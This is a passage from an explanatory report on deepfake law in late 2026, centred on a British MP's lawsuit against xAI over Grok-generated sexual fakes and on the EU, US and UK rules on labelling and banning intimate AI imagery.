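Asato's case, also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images*, could matter most for video. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the material included a fake video of sexual violence, made after Asato had criticised Musk and Grok. She wants the court to order lasting technical measures against such fakes. Her lawyers call the case the first use of privacy law directly against an AI developer. If they win, victims in Britain could sue the company that made the tool, which is far easier to find than an anonymous user.

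### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union imposes two duties to disclose AI content, both of which began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. People who publish deepfakes must label them, but the law firm COBALT explains that this duty covers only those who use AI professionally. A discreet notice is enough for evidently satirical or artistic work.

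The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave generators already on the market extra time to add the marks, until 2 December, three days before the latest evidence in this report. Grok Imagine 1.0 and 1.5 came out early enough to qualify for the extension. Neither duty applied when Musk posted his clip in April. A similar post today might need a label for European viewers because it would promote his own company's product, though he could argue that a small label is enough for a joke about a dog in glasses.

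xAI hasn't joined the voluntary code that explains how to comply. The list of signatories from the European Commission (2026), updated on 18 November, has 266 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax are missing too. Companies can obey the law without signing, but a signature would have told users more about xAI's plans for marking. In 2025 xAI also signed only the safety and security chapter of a separate code for general-purpose AI, as Euronews (2025) reported.

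Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for leaving out required marks.

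The ban on intimate material doesn't apply to partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. This is a large gap, because the typical edit in January put a clothed woman in a bikini.

Under the amended law, enforcement for AI built into a very large platform starts with the platform's own risk reports, which may be weak. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. The Commission can still investigate directly, but it would have to do so without the assessment it is supposed to start from.

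In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime in May 2025 to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. To make a valid request, the victim has to identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and provide a signature and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. As in Europe, a bikini picture would not normally count as an intimate image under the law.

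In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence since January 2024. It became an offence in early 2026 to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it swiftly once they know about it.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers X more fully than the separate Grok app. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images. The law firm Katten explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if it lets users talk only to the chatbot, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. A fake made in the app could therefore come under Ofcom's rules only once someone posts it on X.

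None of the rules on intimate images would help the mayor in the fake water warning. The EU's labelling duties would apply, but they don't require an anonymous prankster acting privately to disclose the fake, so the only required label would be the developer's machine-readable mark. In many US states people can sue over commercial use of their likeness, and Tennessee's law explicitly protects the voice. Britain has no general right to one's own image, so the mayor would have to rely on defamation, privacy or data protection law. A court case would take months, so a quick denial from the city and the water company would do far more good.
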